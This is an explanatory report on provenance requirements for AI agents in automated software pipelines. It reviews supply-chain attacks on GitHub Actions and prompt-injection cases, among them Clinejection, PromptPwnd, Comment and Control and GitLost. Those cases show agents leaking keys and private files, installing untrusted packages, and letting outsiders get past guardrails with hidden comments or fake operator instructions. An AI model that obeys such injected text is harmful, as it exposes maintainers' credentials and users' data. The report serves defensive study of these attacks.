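# Input provenance requirements for AI agents in automated pipelines

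## What is an automated pipeline, and where does an AI agent sit in it?

Many software projects now run AI agents inside the automated pipelines that test, review and release their code. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, edit files and call other services as well as write text. Much of what it reads in a public project comes from strangers, because anyone with an account can submit bug reports, comments and proposed changes. Input provenance requirements specify what information about a text's origin the pipeline must have before an agent reads it.

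Input provenance requirements are meant to determine which inputs an agent may read before it acts, and what authority it then has. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a software security framework, addresses a related problem. It grades the evidence about how a project built and reviewed its software, not the text an agent read along the way.

### From a new issue to a label

An automated pipeline, often called a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, builds, tests, reviews or releases software when something happens in a repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history. The code-hosting site GitHub calls its pipeline service GitHub Actions and introduces it with the example of labeling each new issue, a post in the project's tracker that is usually a bug report or a request. Sorting issues by hand is tedious and takes some reading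 comprehension, so the task suits an AI agent.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the labelling procedure that OpenAI used in the repository of its coding agent, Codex. The procedure begins when an outsider, a person with no write access to the repository, opens an issue. This trigger event starts a workflow, an automated procedure that the maintainers have defined in a file in the repository. The outsider cannot edit that file, and only triggers the workflow and supplies the text of the issue.

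This workflow has two jobs, each a series of steps that run on a single machine, called the runner. If GitHub provides the runner, it is a newly created virtual machine. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a repository token, a credential that lets the job act on this one repository. The token expires when the job ends, which on GitHub's own machines is after six hours at most.

The first job sends Codex a single prompt built from the workflow file. The prompt contains a short instruction to choose labels, the issue's title and body, which GitHub inserts in place of two placeholders, and a request for the answer in a fixed format. A setting in the file lets any GitHub user trigger the agent. The job also needs a key for OpenAI's service, which is a secret, meaning a credential that maintainers store with GitHub for their workflows to use. The second job extracts the labels from the agent's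 answer and applies them, using a token that can edit issues. The person who opened the issue ordinarily could not have applied labels.

This normally causes no problems, but Wang and colleagues identify two points where the stranger's text can influence the project's automation. The first is the prompt, where the text may steer anything the agent can do in the first job. The second is the agent's answer, which an ordinary script in the second job uses without checking. The labeller is a privileged run, meaning a workflow run that can use secrets, a token with write access or a publishing identity.

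How much an agent can reach depends on the set-up, and the default gives it broad access. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in a run shares a single trust domain, with credentials in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. This is convenient for a fixed script, whose behaviour the maintainers know in advance, but an agent decides what to do at run time, based partly on what it has just read. Microsoft (2026) describes the same arrangement across vendors, in which event text goes into a prompt, the pipeline acts on the output, and the agent runs alongside secrets and tools such as a command shell.

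### Code from outside, shared files and the right to publish

Outsiders can propose code as well as text. They copy the repository (a fork), change the copy and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the change. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes two triggers that can run a workflow in response. Under the ordinary pull request trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed change. Since the outsider may have rewritten that file, GitHub gives the run a read-only token and withholds the other secrets. Under the second trigger, pull_request_target, GitHub runs the workflow file from the project's default branch, its main line of code, and gives the run the secrets and a token with write access.

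This split affects an agent that reviews outside contributions, because without secrets the agent has no key to call its model. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) switched Google's Gemini workflow to the second trigger for this reason in *GitInject*, a framework for testing attacks in live pipelines. GitHub scheduled a default block on that trigger in public repositories for December 2, 2026, though maintainers can lift the block.

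Runs also share files through a cache, which keeps downloaded dependencies and other reusable material so that the next run need not fetch them again. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, access to the cache depends on the branch, not the workflow, so a file saved by one workflow can be loaded by another that has far more authority. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that runs outsiders can trigger may still read the default branch's cache but can no longer write to it.

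A pipeline may also have the right to publish. A project that releases packages through a registry such as npm, for JavaScript, used to keep a long-lived publishing token among its secrets. OpenID Connect (OIDC) replaces that with a short-lived identity token that GitHub signs for one job. The maintainers register a trusted workflow with npm, which then accepts releases from it. PyPI, the registry for Python, works in much the same way. The sample token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* lists the repository, the branch, the commit, the workflow, the trigger event and the user who triggered it, but has no field for what the run read. If a stranger's text misled an agent in a publishing workflow, the registry would still receive a valid identity token.

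### How many projects do this

A workflow can call reusable components known as actions. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's code and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI action. Wang and colleagues looked for workflows that use any of roughly a thousand AI-assisted actions and collected 13,392 such workflows from 10,792 repositories.

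These figures count files that mention an agent, but strangers cannot start many of those agents. The Claude Code action runs only for people with write access unless a maintainer opens it to others, as sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* notes. However, a maintainer may well start the agent to look at a stranger's issue. The tasks GitHub recommends for agents also tend to involve material from outsiders: triaging issues, drafting documentation, researching dependencies and proposing improvements for people to review. GitHub still recommends ordinary scripts for builds, tests and deployments.

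### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when an agent follows instructions in text that it should have treated as data. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the comparison misleads people who know SQL injection well. A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model can't keep the two separate in this way, because it receives everything as one stream of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token.

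Developers use special tags to mark which parts of that stream come from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags control the model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, so that only the tag differed, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as coming from the user.

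So the model was judging the passage by its style. The same held in the case closest to a pipeline, where text in the style of a user arrives under a tool's tag. In one model, the classifier still read that text as the user's at 87.6 percent. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. These measurements require access to a model's internals, so they come from openly released models. The strongest commercial models may keep roles apart better.

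Models resist attacks better than they did. According to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's figures, every attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed across 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time with Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent with Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for injected text. A rate like Opus 5's may be tolerable for one person's assistant, but an agent that reads a public repository is harder to protect because anyone can post there and try again with new wording. Separating a database command from its data protects the command however clever the text is, and nothing comparable exists yet for models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters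 and role labels as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

Labelling has a further difficulty that better training would not remove, because the issue's text is supposed to influence the label. Someone who describes a cosmetic flaw as a catastrophic crash may get the urgent label without giving the agent any instruction.

### What an agent reads, and who can write it

Isbarov and colleagues draw the main trust boundary between the operator's instructions and content from outside. In practice, an agent reads more than two kinds of input, and some kinds can fall on either side of that boundary depending on the circumstances.

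| Input | What it contains | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator prompt | The task in the workflow file, plus instructions that come with the action | People with write access to the repository; the action's supplier |
| Instruction files | Standing guidance in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Maintainers on the default branch; the author of a pull request on its branch |
| Event text | Titles, descriptions and comments on issues and pull requests | In a public repository, almost anyone with an account |
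| Repository code | Source files, comments in the code, third-party dependencies | Maintainers for what they have merged; a pull request's author for what they have not; outside developers for dependencies |
| Tool results | Output of commands, logs, replies from other services | Whoever wrote the material that the tool fetched or ran |
| Web pages | Documentation, forum posts, anything the agent looks up | Whoever controls the page, and often its commenters |

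Instruction files are a deceptively risky input. An agent loads them as guidance from its operator, which is sensible when they come from the default branch. But a workflow that reviews a pull request often checks out the proposed version of the repository, including any instruction file an outsider has added or altered. Isbarov and colleagues found that the agents' command-line programs load such a file with the operator's authority before the review begins. Frontier models increasingly resist commands in a pull request's description, but that resistance helps little here because the pipeline has presented the outsider's text as the operator's.

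A stranger's text can also reach the agent through tool results. For example, a workflow might leave an issue's body out of the prompt but let the agent fetch it a moment later.

### Provenance, integrity and safety

GitHub records who opened every issue. When the labelling workflow pastes an issue's title and body into its prompt, it leaves that record out, and the model receives a single string that mixes the maintainers' text with the stranger's. The missing information is input provenance, a verifiable account of who wrote an input, where it came from and who has vetted it since. This account has to be verifiable from outside the text, because Ye and colleagues found that a plain statement about who is speaking can shift how a model perceives a passage, and an attacker can write such a statement as easily as anyone else.

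An integrity level ranks how far to trust an input, based on the record. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a scale already in use. Merged material, meaning accepted pull requests and commits on the default branch, ranks highest. "Approved" content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators comes next, followed by "unapproved" content from other contributors, then content from newcomers with no history, and finally content from users the maintainers have blocked. The author's standing sets the initial rank, and a trusted person can raise it by endorsing that particular item. For example, a stranger's code reaches the top rank once a maintainer merges it. GitHub also counts everything in a private repository as approved, in effect treating admission to the repository as vetting.

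Knowing where a text came from does not establish that it is harmless. GitHub Next concedes that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account will write comments that rank as approved. An honest maintainer who pastes in an error log from elsewhere creates a milder version of the problem, since the record names the maintainer but somebody else wrote the words. Text from strangers can also be harmless, and most strangers are just reporting bugs. The same distinction applies to software packages. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023) describes build provenance as a verifiable link from a package to its source code and build instructions. Ledger warns developers who use its packages that this link does not guarantee safe code.

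Provenance is useful because a pipeline can act on it without evaluating the text. Filtering inputs by origin requires only facts the platform already has, and it avoids the need to predict how suspicious wording will be rephrased.

The other question is how much authority the agent should have. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would abolish the issue labeller, because the outsider cannot add labels and so the agent could not either. The maintainers want a narrow exception, in which the agent picks from a fixed list and its answer can do nothing else. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a wrong label can cause. Often it wastes only a few seconds of a maintainer's time, and GitHub does not let a label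 applied with the repository token start another workflow. But GitHub's integrity scale lets maintainers name certain labels as endorsements, and under its documented rules an item with one of these labels rises to "approved". If the agent's list included such a label, the agent could promote the text it had just read.

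## How did outsiders' events reach privileged credentials before agents were involved?

Outsiders were reaching pipelines' credentials well before any agent read an issue, through a few faults in ordinary scripts that security researchers had documented for years. These cases are useful because there was no model to persuade, so each failure depended on where text or code came from and whether the pipeline checked its origin.

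### The recurring faults

The best-known fault involves pull_request_target, a trigger that gives a workflow run the repository's secrets even when an outsider's pull request started it. GitHub created it for jobs that need elevated trust, such as checks that must log in to a private package registry. The trigger does little harm if the workflow only labels or comments on the pull request. But if the workflow fetches and builds the proposed code, the outsider's code runs with the repository's authority, because building a project involves running parts of it, such as its install scripts and tests. This is known as a "pwn request", and GitHub (2026) calls it the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents.

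Script injection lets an outsider's text run as commands. When a script in a workflow file contains a placeholder for an issue's title, GitHub fills it in before the shell reads the script, so a stranger's title becomes part of the program. This is the same error as SQL injection, and the fix is similar. The workflow can pass the text to the script as a variable, which the shell treats as data. Maintainers still miss cases, partly because some of the dangerous fields don't look like places to put a command. In March 2026, a warning on the Openwall security list described a bot that was attacking public repositories, in some cases through branch names and file paths. A month later, according to Trend Micro, attackers used script injection to start the release pipeline of a project called elementary-data. The pipeline signed a malicious package and published it to PyPI.

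A shared cache lets a low-trust run leave files for a high-trust one. Under the ordinary pull request trigger, GitHub restricts whatever a run saves to that pull request, so the default branch cannot load it. But runs under pull_request_target counted as runs of the default branch, and until June 2026 they could save to the same cache that release workflows loaded from. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* traces the technique to research that Adnan Khan published in 2024. Restricting the repository token did not block the technique. When GitHub asked users for comments on a redesign, it explained that every run automatically received a separate credential for the cache, including runs driven by AI agents that may act on untrusted input.

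The last fault concerns third-party actions, which a workflow usually refers to by publisher, name and version tag. Anyone who controls an action's repository can point the tag to different code. The next run then executes the new code, even though nothing has changed in the project's own repository. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes how attackers repointed 76 of the 77 release tags of trivy-action, which runs a popular vulnerability scanner.

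Maintainers can avoid this by referring to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code but doesn't show where it came from. GitHub links a repository with its forks, so a reference can name the original repository and still lead to a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork. The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack in May that used such an "imposter commit".

### March 2025: reviewdog and tj-actions

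The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a pull request or commit changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to FortiGuard Labs' *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*. The attack on it seems to have begun with another action, reviewdog/action-setup, which installs a code-review tool.

CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, says that reviewdog's action-setup was compromised from 18:42 to 20:31 UTC on March 11. Anyone who used its v1 tag in that period ran code that wrote the job's secrets into its log. OSV's *CVE-2025-30154* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, adds that other reviewdog actions built on action-setup were affected "regardless of version or pinning method". Even if a maintainer had pinned one of those actions to a commit hash, it would still have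 fetched action-setup by its movable tag.

CISA says this "potentially enabled" the compromise of tj-actions. The security firm Wiz was more definite, according to SensorsTechForum. It found that the tj-actions repository ran an action that relied on reviewdog/action-setup, and that attackers obtained an access token for tj-actions at about the same time. It was still unclear how they had broken into reviewdog.

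The next stage is better documented. According to the official description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, the attackers moved the tags v1 to v45.0.7 to a single malicious commit on March 14 and 15, so choosing an older version gave no protection. The code again wrote secrets to logs, which anyone can read in a public repository. CISA lists access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. It told organisations to check every project that had used the action between the start of March 12 and noon on March 15, a wider window than the two days in the vulnerability record. Version 46.0.1 fixed the problem.

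The boundary that failed here was between a project and code it had chosen to import. The attackers were outsiders to the thousands of projects that used tj-actions, but they had gained write access to tj-actions itself. Each job that ran their code gave it access to whatever credentials the job held.

The workflow files named the right publisher and a genuine tag, so the code's origin looked correct at that level. GitHub could resolve the tag to an exact commit at any time, and comparing that commit with the previous week's would have shown that the tag had been moved. But a workflow that refers to a tag makes no such comparison. It relies on the publisher's name, without checking whether anyone has reviewed the code the tag points to.

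### May 2026: from a pull request to 84 malicious releases

TanStack maintains open-source JavaScript libraries. On May 11, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages without stealing an npm token. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute.

The attacker had forked TanStack's router repository the previous evening and renamed the fork so that it would not turn up in a search for forks. In the malicious commit, the attacker listed the author as "claude", with an invented GitHub email address. Git accepts any name in the author field, so the name is a claim by whoever made the commit and does not count as provenance.

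At 10:49 UTC the attacker opened a pull request with a title about simplifying a build. GitHub can hold a newcomer's workflows until a maintainer approves them, and it held TanStack's ordinary pull request checks, which were never approved. But workflows triggered by pull_request_target do not need that approval, even though they have more authority than the ordinary checks. Two of them started automatically. One applied labels, and the other measured how large the libraries would be after the change.

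The attacker added the malicious code at 11:11. The measuring job fetched it, installed the project's dependencies and ran the build. By 11:29 the job had saved 1.1 gigabytes of package files to the default branch's cache, under the name the release workflow would later look for. Two minutes later, the attacker reset the pull request so that it showed no changed files, closed it and deleted the branch, but the cache entry remained.

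Whoever wrote this workflow had seen part of the danger and separated the measuring job from the job that posted the results. A comment described the measuring job as untrusted, with read-only permissions. But those permissions applied to the repository token, and the job saved its cache with the other credential. The postmortem leaves open whether the job's setup step saved the cache. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) and SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* both trace the poisoned cache to this workflow.

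Nothing visible happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned files, and the attacker's malware ran during the build. The workflow was authorized to request an OIDC token for publishing. The malware took that token from the runner's memory and published directly to npm.

The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests. npm received the first set of packages at 19:20 and a second at 19:26, from another run started by a second merge. GitHub recorded both runs as failures. From npm's side, the releases still came from the right repository, workflow and branch, and they carried valid attestations, which are signed statements about how they were built.

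An outside researcher reported the packages about half an hour after the first releases. TanStack had no alert of its own, and it considers the broken tests lucky because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The malware collected credentials from machines that installed the packages and tried to republish other packages their owners maintained. One victim, the software company Grafana Labs, concluded in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion stayed within its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

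TanStack stresses that the attack needed every step to succeed. The outsider's code had to get into the repository's cache, then into the release run, and from there to npm. The code's origin was recorded only for the first step. GitHub recorded which account had opened the pull request, that it came from a fork, and that the author was new, but the measuring workflow used none of this.

The provenance record stopped at the cache. As trackr.live points out, GitHub's list of cache entries shows each one's name, branch, size and dates, but not the account, run or event that created it. The audit log covers some deletions but has no documented event for creation. The poisoned entry was therefore indistinguishable from a legitimate one, and a release workflow designed to refuse outsiders' files would have had nothing to check. Recording who opened a pull request is of limited use unless the record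 also covers the files that the pull request's code produces.

### September 2026: commands hidden in issues

The most recent campaign needed no code from a fork. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's account of research by the security firm Radware. Someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on September 1. Each contained a command inside an HTML comment. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, so a maintainer viewing the page would see nothing odd, but a workflow receives the full text.

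The command could only run where a workflow pasted the post's text directly into a shell script. Radware found evidence that it ran in two cases and could not tell whether the attacker had changed any code. The title of Radware's own report, by Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, also mentions attempts to extract data from the pipelines. Two executions from 83 posts is a low rate, though there may have been others that left no evidence. The attacker could tolerate a low rate because issues are free to post and one script can post dozens of them.

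GitHub supplied the account name with the text of every post, but the vulnerable workflows used the text and ignored the name. Checking the name would have blocked these commands, but passing the text to the script as data is a more direct fix, because the script can then safely handle a post from anyone. That fix isn't available for an agent, so its security depends more on checking where the input came from.

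### What GitHub has changed

GitHub has closed several of these paths, mostly by changing workflow defaults. In an early change, in February 2023, it made the repository token read-only by default for new organisations and personal repositories, but left existing settings alone. A read-only token was no defence in TanStack's measuring job, because the cache had a separate credential.

Since December 8, 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow file for pull_request_target from the default branch. A maintainer who fixes the file there no longer has to worry about a vulnerable copy on an older branch. This change would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the vulnerable file was on the default branch.

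On June 18, 2026, GitHub released version 7 of checkout, the standard action for fetching a repository's code. By default, this version does not fetch a fork's pull request in workflows triggered by pull_request_target or in workflows that start after another workflow has handled a pull request. Maintainers can turn this protection off with a setting whose name includes "unsafe" so that reviewers will notice it. GitHub acknowledges that the protection does not cover code fetched in other ways or workflows triggered by a comment.

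GitHub also planned to add the block to older versions of checkout on July 16, but postponed it. Projects that use a movable tag will receive the protection automatically, through the same mechanism that delivered malicious code to users of tj-actions. Projects that followed the advice to pin their actions to a commit hash will have to upgrade manually.

The read-only rule for the default branch's cache followed on June 26, though runs started by a push, a schedule or a manual command can still write to it. The rule blocks the step in which TanStack's measuring job saved its files. A narrower opening remains because a workflow started by a trusted event may still read untrusted input. For example, a scheduled run that processes outsiders' text can still save to the cache. trackr.live also notes that the announcement doesn't name a release of GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies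 run on their own machines. GitHub has since added a cache-mode setting that lets maintainers limit a single workflow or job to the cache access it needs.

Other changes limit who can start a workflow and what a thief can do with stolen credentials. In June 2026 GitHub began previewing rules that let a repository or organisation specify which people and events may trigger workflows, and it has since made them generally available. The default block on pull_request_target, which it scheduled for December 2, is a stricter limit of the same kind. GitHub's July review of its measures, by Greg Ose and Zachary Steindler, also covers npm, where since May a project can require a person to approve each new version with a second login factor before it is released. This addresses a weakness TanStack found in its own set-up, where any code running in the release workflow could obtain the right to publish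 and nobody reviewed individual releases. The feature protects only the projects that turn it on.

Maintainers still have much to do. None of these defaults prevents a workflow from pasting an issue's text into a script, and the September campaign came more than two months after the June changes. Maintainers also have to find out which other actions their actions call, since reviewdog's users could be exposed through a dependency they had never named. They have to decide whether a workflow that publishes should load cached files, which TanStack's release workflow no longer does. They also have to audit old workflows. TanStack had never audited its use of pull_request_target, and according to heise's *After cyberattacks*, it later admitted that it had been too careless about a trigger GitHub had warned about for years. It has removed the trigger from its pipeline.

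GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, has a query that can help find workflows that fetch untrusted code and then save to a shared cache. trackr.live recommends the query but doesn't claim it would have caught TanStack's workflow, because confirming this would require running it on the vulnerable version.

### Was the origin unknown, or known and ignored?

TanStack appears twice below because the answer changed between its two runs.

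| Case | What the outsider controlled | What authority it met | Had the system recorded the origin? | Unknown or ignored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reviewdog and tj-actions, March 2025 | The code behind the actions' version tags | The secrets of each job that used the actions | In part: publisher and tag in the workflow file, with the current commit available from GitHub | Known by name; workflows did not check whether the code had changed |
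| TanStack's measuring run, May 2026 | Code in a pull request from a fork | Write access to the default branch's cache | Yes: account, fork and newcomer status | Known and ignored |
| TanStack's release run, May 2026 | Files in the cache | The project's publishing identity at npm | No: cache entries did not identify the run or account that created them | Unknown |
| Issue campaign, September 2026 | The text of issues, pull requests and comments | A shell in the pipeline, with whatever credentials the workflow held | Yes: the account behind each post | Known and ignored |

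## What has gone wrong since agents began to read outsiders' text?

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install in their editor or run from the command line. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up a different agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to respond to new issues in Cline's repository. They removed it 50 days later. Until then, anyone with a GitHub account might have been able to tamper with Cline's releases. Eight days after the removal, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline.

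### How a triage job endangered Cline's releases

*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes a workflow that started whenever someone opened an issue. By default, only people with write access can start the Claude Code action, but the maintainers had switched that rule off. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

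Khan found that a title could get the agent to install a package written by a stranger. Installing a package can run code chosen by its author, and the agent had no chance to inspect that code first. Khan tested this in a copy of the repository with his own API key, and the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package every time.

The triage job held little worth stealing. Cline had restricted its repository token, its only secret was a key for Anthropic's service, and the publishing credentials belonged to other workflows. But the job could write to the default branch's cache, and the workflow that published Cline's nightly preview loaded its dependencies from there. Code planted in that cache, as in the TanStack attack three months later, would have run in the job that held the nightly publishing credentials. GitHub's June 2026 rule now blocks that cache write.

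The credentials for Cline's nightly releases could also publish production releases, even though the production release workflow did not use the cache. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie each token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but the nightly and production versions of Cline's command-line tool shared a package. The maintainers had limited the triage job's credentials, but not the files it could leave for a more powerful job.

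Khan reported this on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried three more times, once by writing to Cline's chief executive, and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the triage workflow the same day, stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows and began replacing credentials.

### The release of February 17

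On February 10, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all its old publishing tokens and that an audit of releases since December had found nothing unauthorised. It later admitted that it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Cline's advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), says the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The editor extensions were unaffected.

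The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline marked the version as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after publication. The package had around 90,000 downloads a week.

The accounts differ on how the thief got the token. Cline's advisory, its letters to Khan, and the opening of its postmortem, as quoted by the AI Incident Database, attribute the release to a compromised token but don't explain how it was stolen. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw.

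Some evidence supports Snyk's version. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly release workflow failed several times in a way that matches the traces of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published. Khan says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. Somebody else therefore appears to have tampered with the cache before the disclosure, but Khan could not tell whether they got in through the triage agent, which he calls the most obvious path.

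The triage agent provided a route to the npm token, and Cline failed to revoke the token after learning of the danger. The thief probably used that route, but this has not been proven. Cline has since moved its npm releases to OIDC, which removes the long-lived token. But the TanStack attack showed that OIDC does not protect a release workflow that loads an outsider's files.

### Credentials next to the agent

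The best-known cases besides Cline are demonstrations that researchers reported to the vendors. In December 2025 the security firm Aikido published one against the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that a workflow in the repository gave each new issue's title and body to a Gemini model for triage. The agent had access to keys for Gemini and Google Cloud, a GitHub token that could write to the repository, and a tool for editing issues.

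Aikido tested the workflow in a private fork with test credentials. Text written to look like additional operator instructions led the agent to copy the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies had pipelines with the same pattern, although outsiders could start only some of the affected workflows.

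In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published a set of attacks he called Comment and Control. The attacks worked against three vendors' agents, each of which could run commands in an environment that also held secrets. The table is based on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

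| Agent | Input | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | Ran commands and disclosed credentials in a review finding or the log | Rated it critical, blocked one command and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Comments on an issue | Disclosed a full API key | Added guardrail text to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
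| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | Searched for secrets and got past GitHub's three runtime defences | Called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |

For the Copilot attack to work, a maintainer also had to assign the issue to the agent. But the comment was invisible on the page, so the maintainer would have assigned the issue without seeing all the text the agent would read.

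Guan thought the fixes left the underlying problem in place. Google's new instructions work only if the model follows them, and the agent kept the same tools. Anthropic blocked one command but left its reviewing agent with far broader access than a review needs. Guan expected a modified attack on that agent to work, though he did not attempt a full bypass. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Guan co-wrote, reports that the team's disclosures led to acknowledgements and bounties from GitHub, Google and Anthropic, among others.

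Microsoft found a similar gap in the Claude Code action that spring. Anthropic had removed credentials from the environment where the agent's shell commands ran, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox and could still reach the Anthropic key. In Microsoft's lab, an injected prompt got the key past both the model's refusals and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. On May 5, six days after Microsoft reported the problem, Anthropic blocked access to the files involved.

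### Checks on who can start the agent

The Claude Code action's write-access rule is a more basic defence. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, June 1, 2026) showed that an outsider could get past it. In one of the action's two modes, the permission check accepted any GitHub App, an automated account that developers create to work with GitHub. This was unsafe because anyone can create an app, and it can open an issue in a public repository where no administrator has installed it.

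An outsider could therefore supply the text for a privileged run. By default, the action obtains a token that can write to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anthropic also used the action in the repository that holds the action's source code, so an attacker could have changed that code and reached the projects that depend on it. RyotaK made a test commit to show that the attack worked. He reported the flaw on January 12, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

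RyotaK also found a mistake in an example workflow that Anthropic provided and many projects had copied. The mistake let any user start a triage agent whose token could edit issues. An outsider who extracted that token could wait for a maintainer to open an issue that mentioned Claude, then change the text before a second, more powerful agent read it. GitHub would still list the maintainer as the author, and the second agent's workflow checked who had opened the issue but not who had written its current text.

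In response, Anthropic stopped the action from publishing a summary of each run by default, removed credentials from its child processes and made it ignore text edited after a run was triggered. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total, including a bonus for finding ways around its fixes.

These timing checks are easy to get wrong. In *Claude Code Action Bug*, Sood describes a later version of the action in which the permission check and the cut-off time for comments referred to different events. This undermined a filter meant to exclude anything added after the run was authorised. RyotaK, who had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system by June, recommends against opening the action to outsiders even when its permissions are limited.

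### A leak without a stolen credential

In July 2026, the security firm Noma published *GitLost*, which involved GitHub's own Agentic Workflows, a product that lets maintainers write an agent's task in ordinary language. Levi set up a workflow that read an issue after it was assigned and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

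Levi wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. Both repositories belonged to Noma, so no customer lost data. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this kind of disclosure, but Levi got past them after trying several variations of the request.

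The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) put more of the responsibility on the workflow's configuration. Both descriptions seem fair, because whoever configures such a workflow chooses to let the agent read private data and write publicly, and GitHub's guardrails did not make that combination safe. The maintainers' own permissions covered every step, so the agent did not have to steal a key or run a stranger's program.

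### Attacks outside the laboratory

RyotaK says attackers had exploited variants of the faulty example workflow before he published. Microsoft also saw injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to add malicious code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the code would have run in visitors' browsers and sent their session credentials to the attacker. The repository was a fork of a major project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test the method.

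The most systematic evidence comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), by the two Radware researchers who also reported the September campaign against shell scripts. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They then reviewed the candidates by hand and excluded commands aimed at ordinary scripts and text that was clearly a security test.

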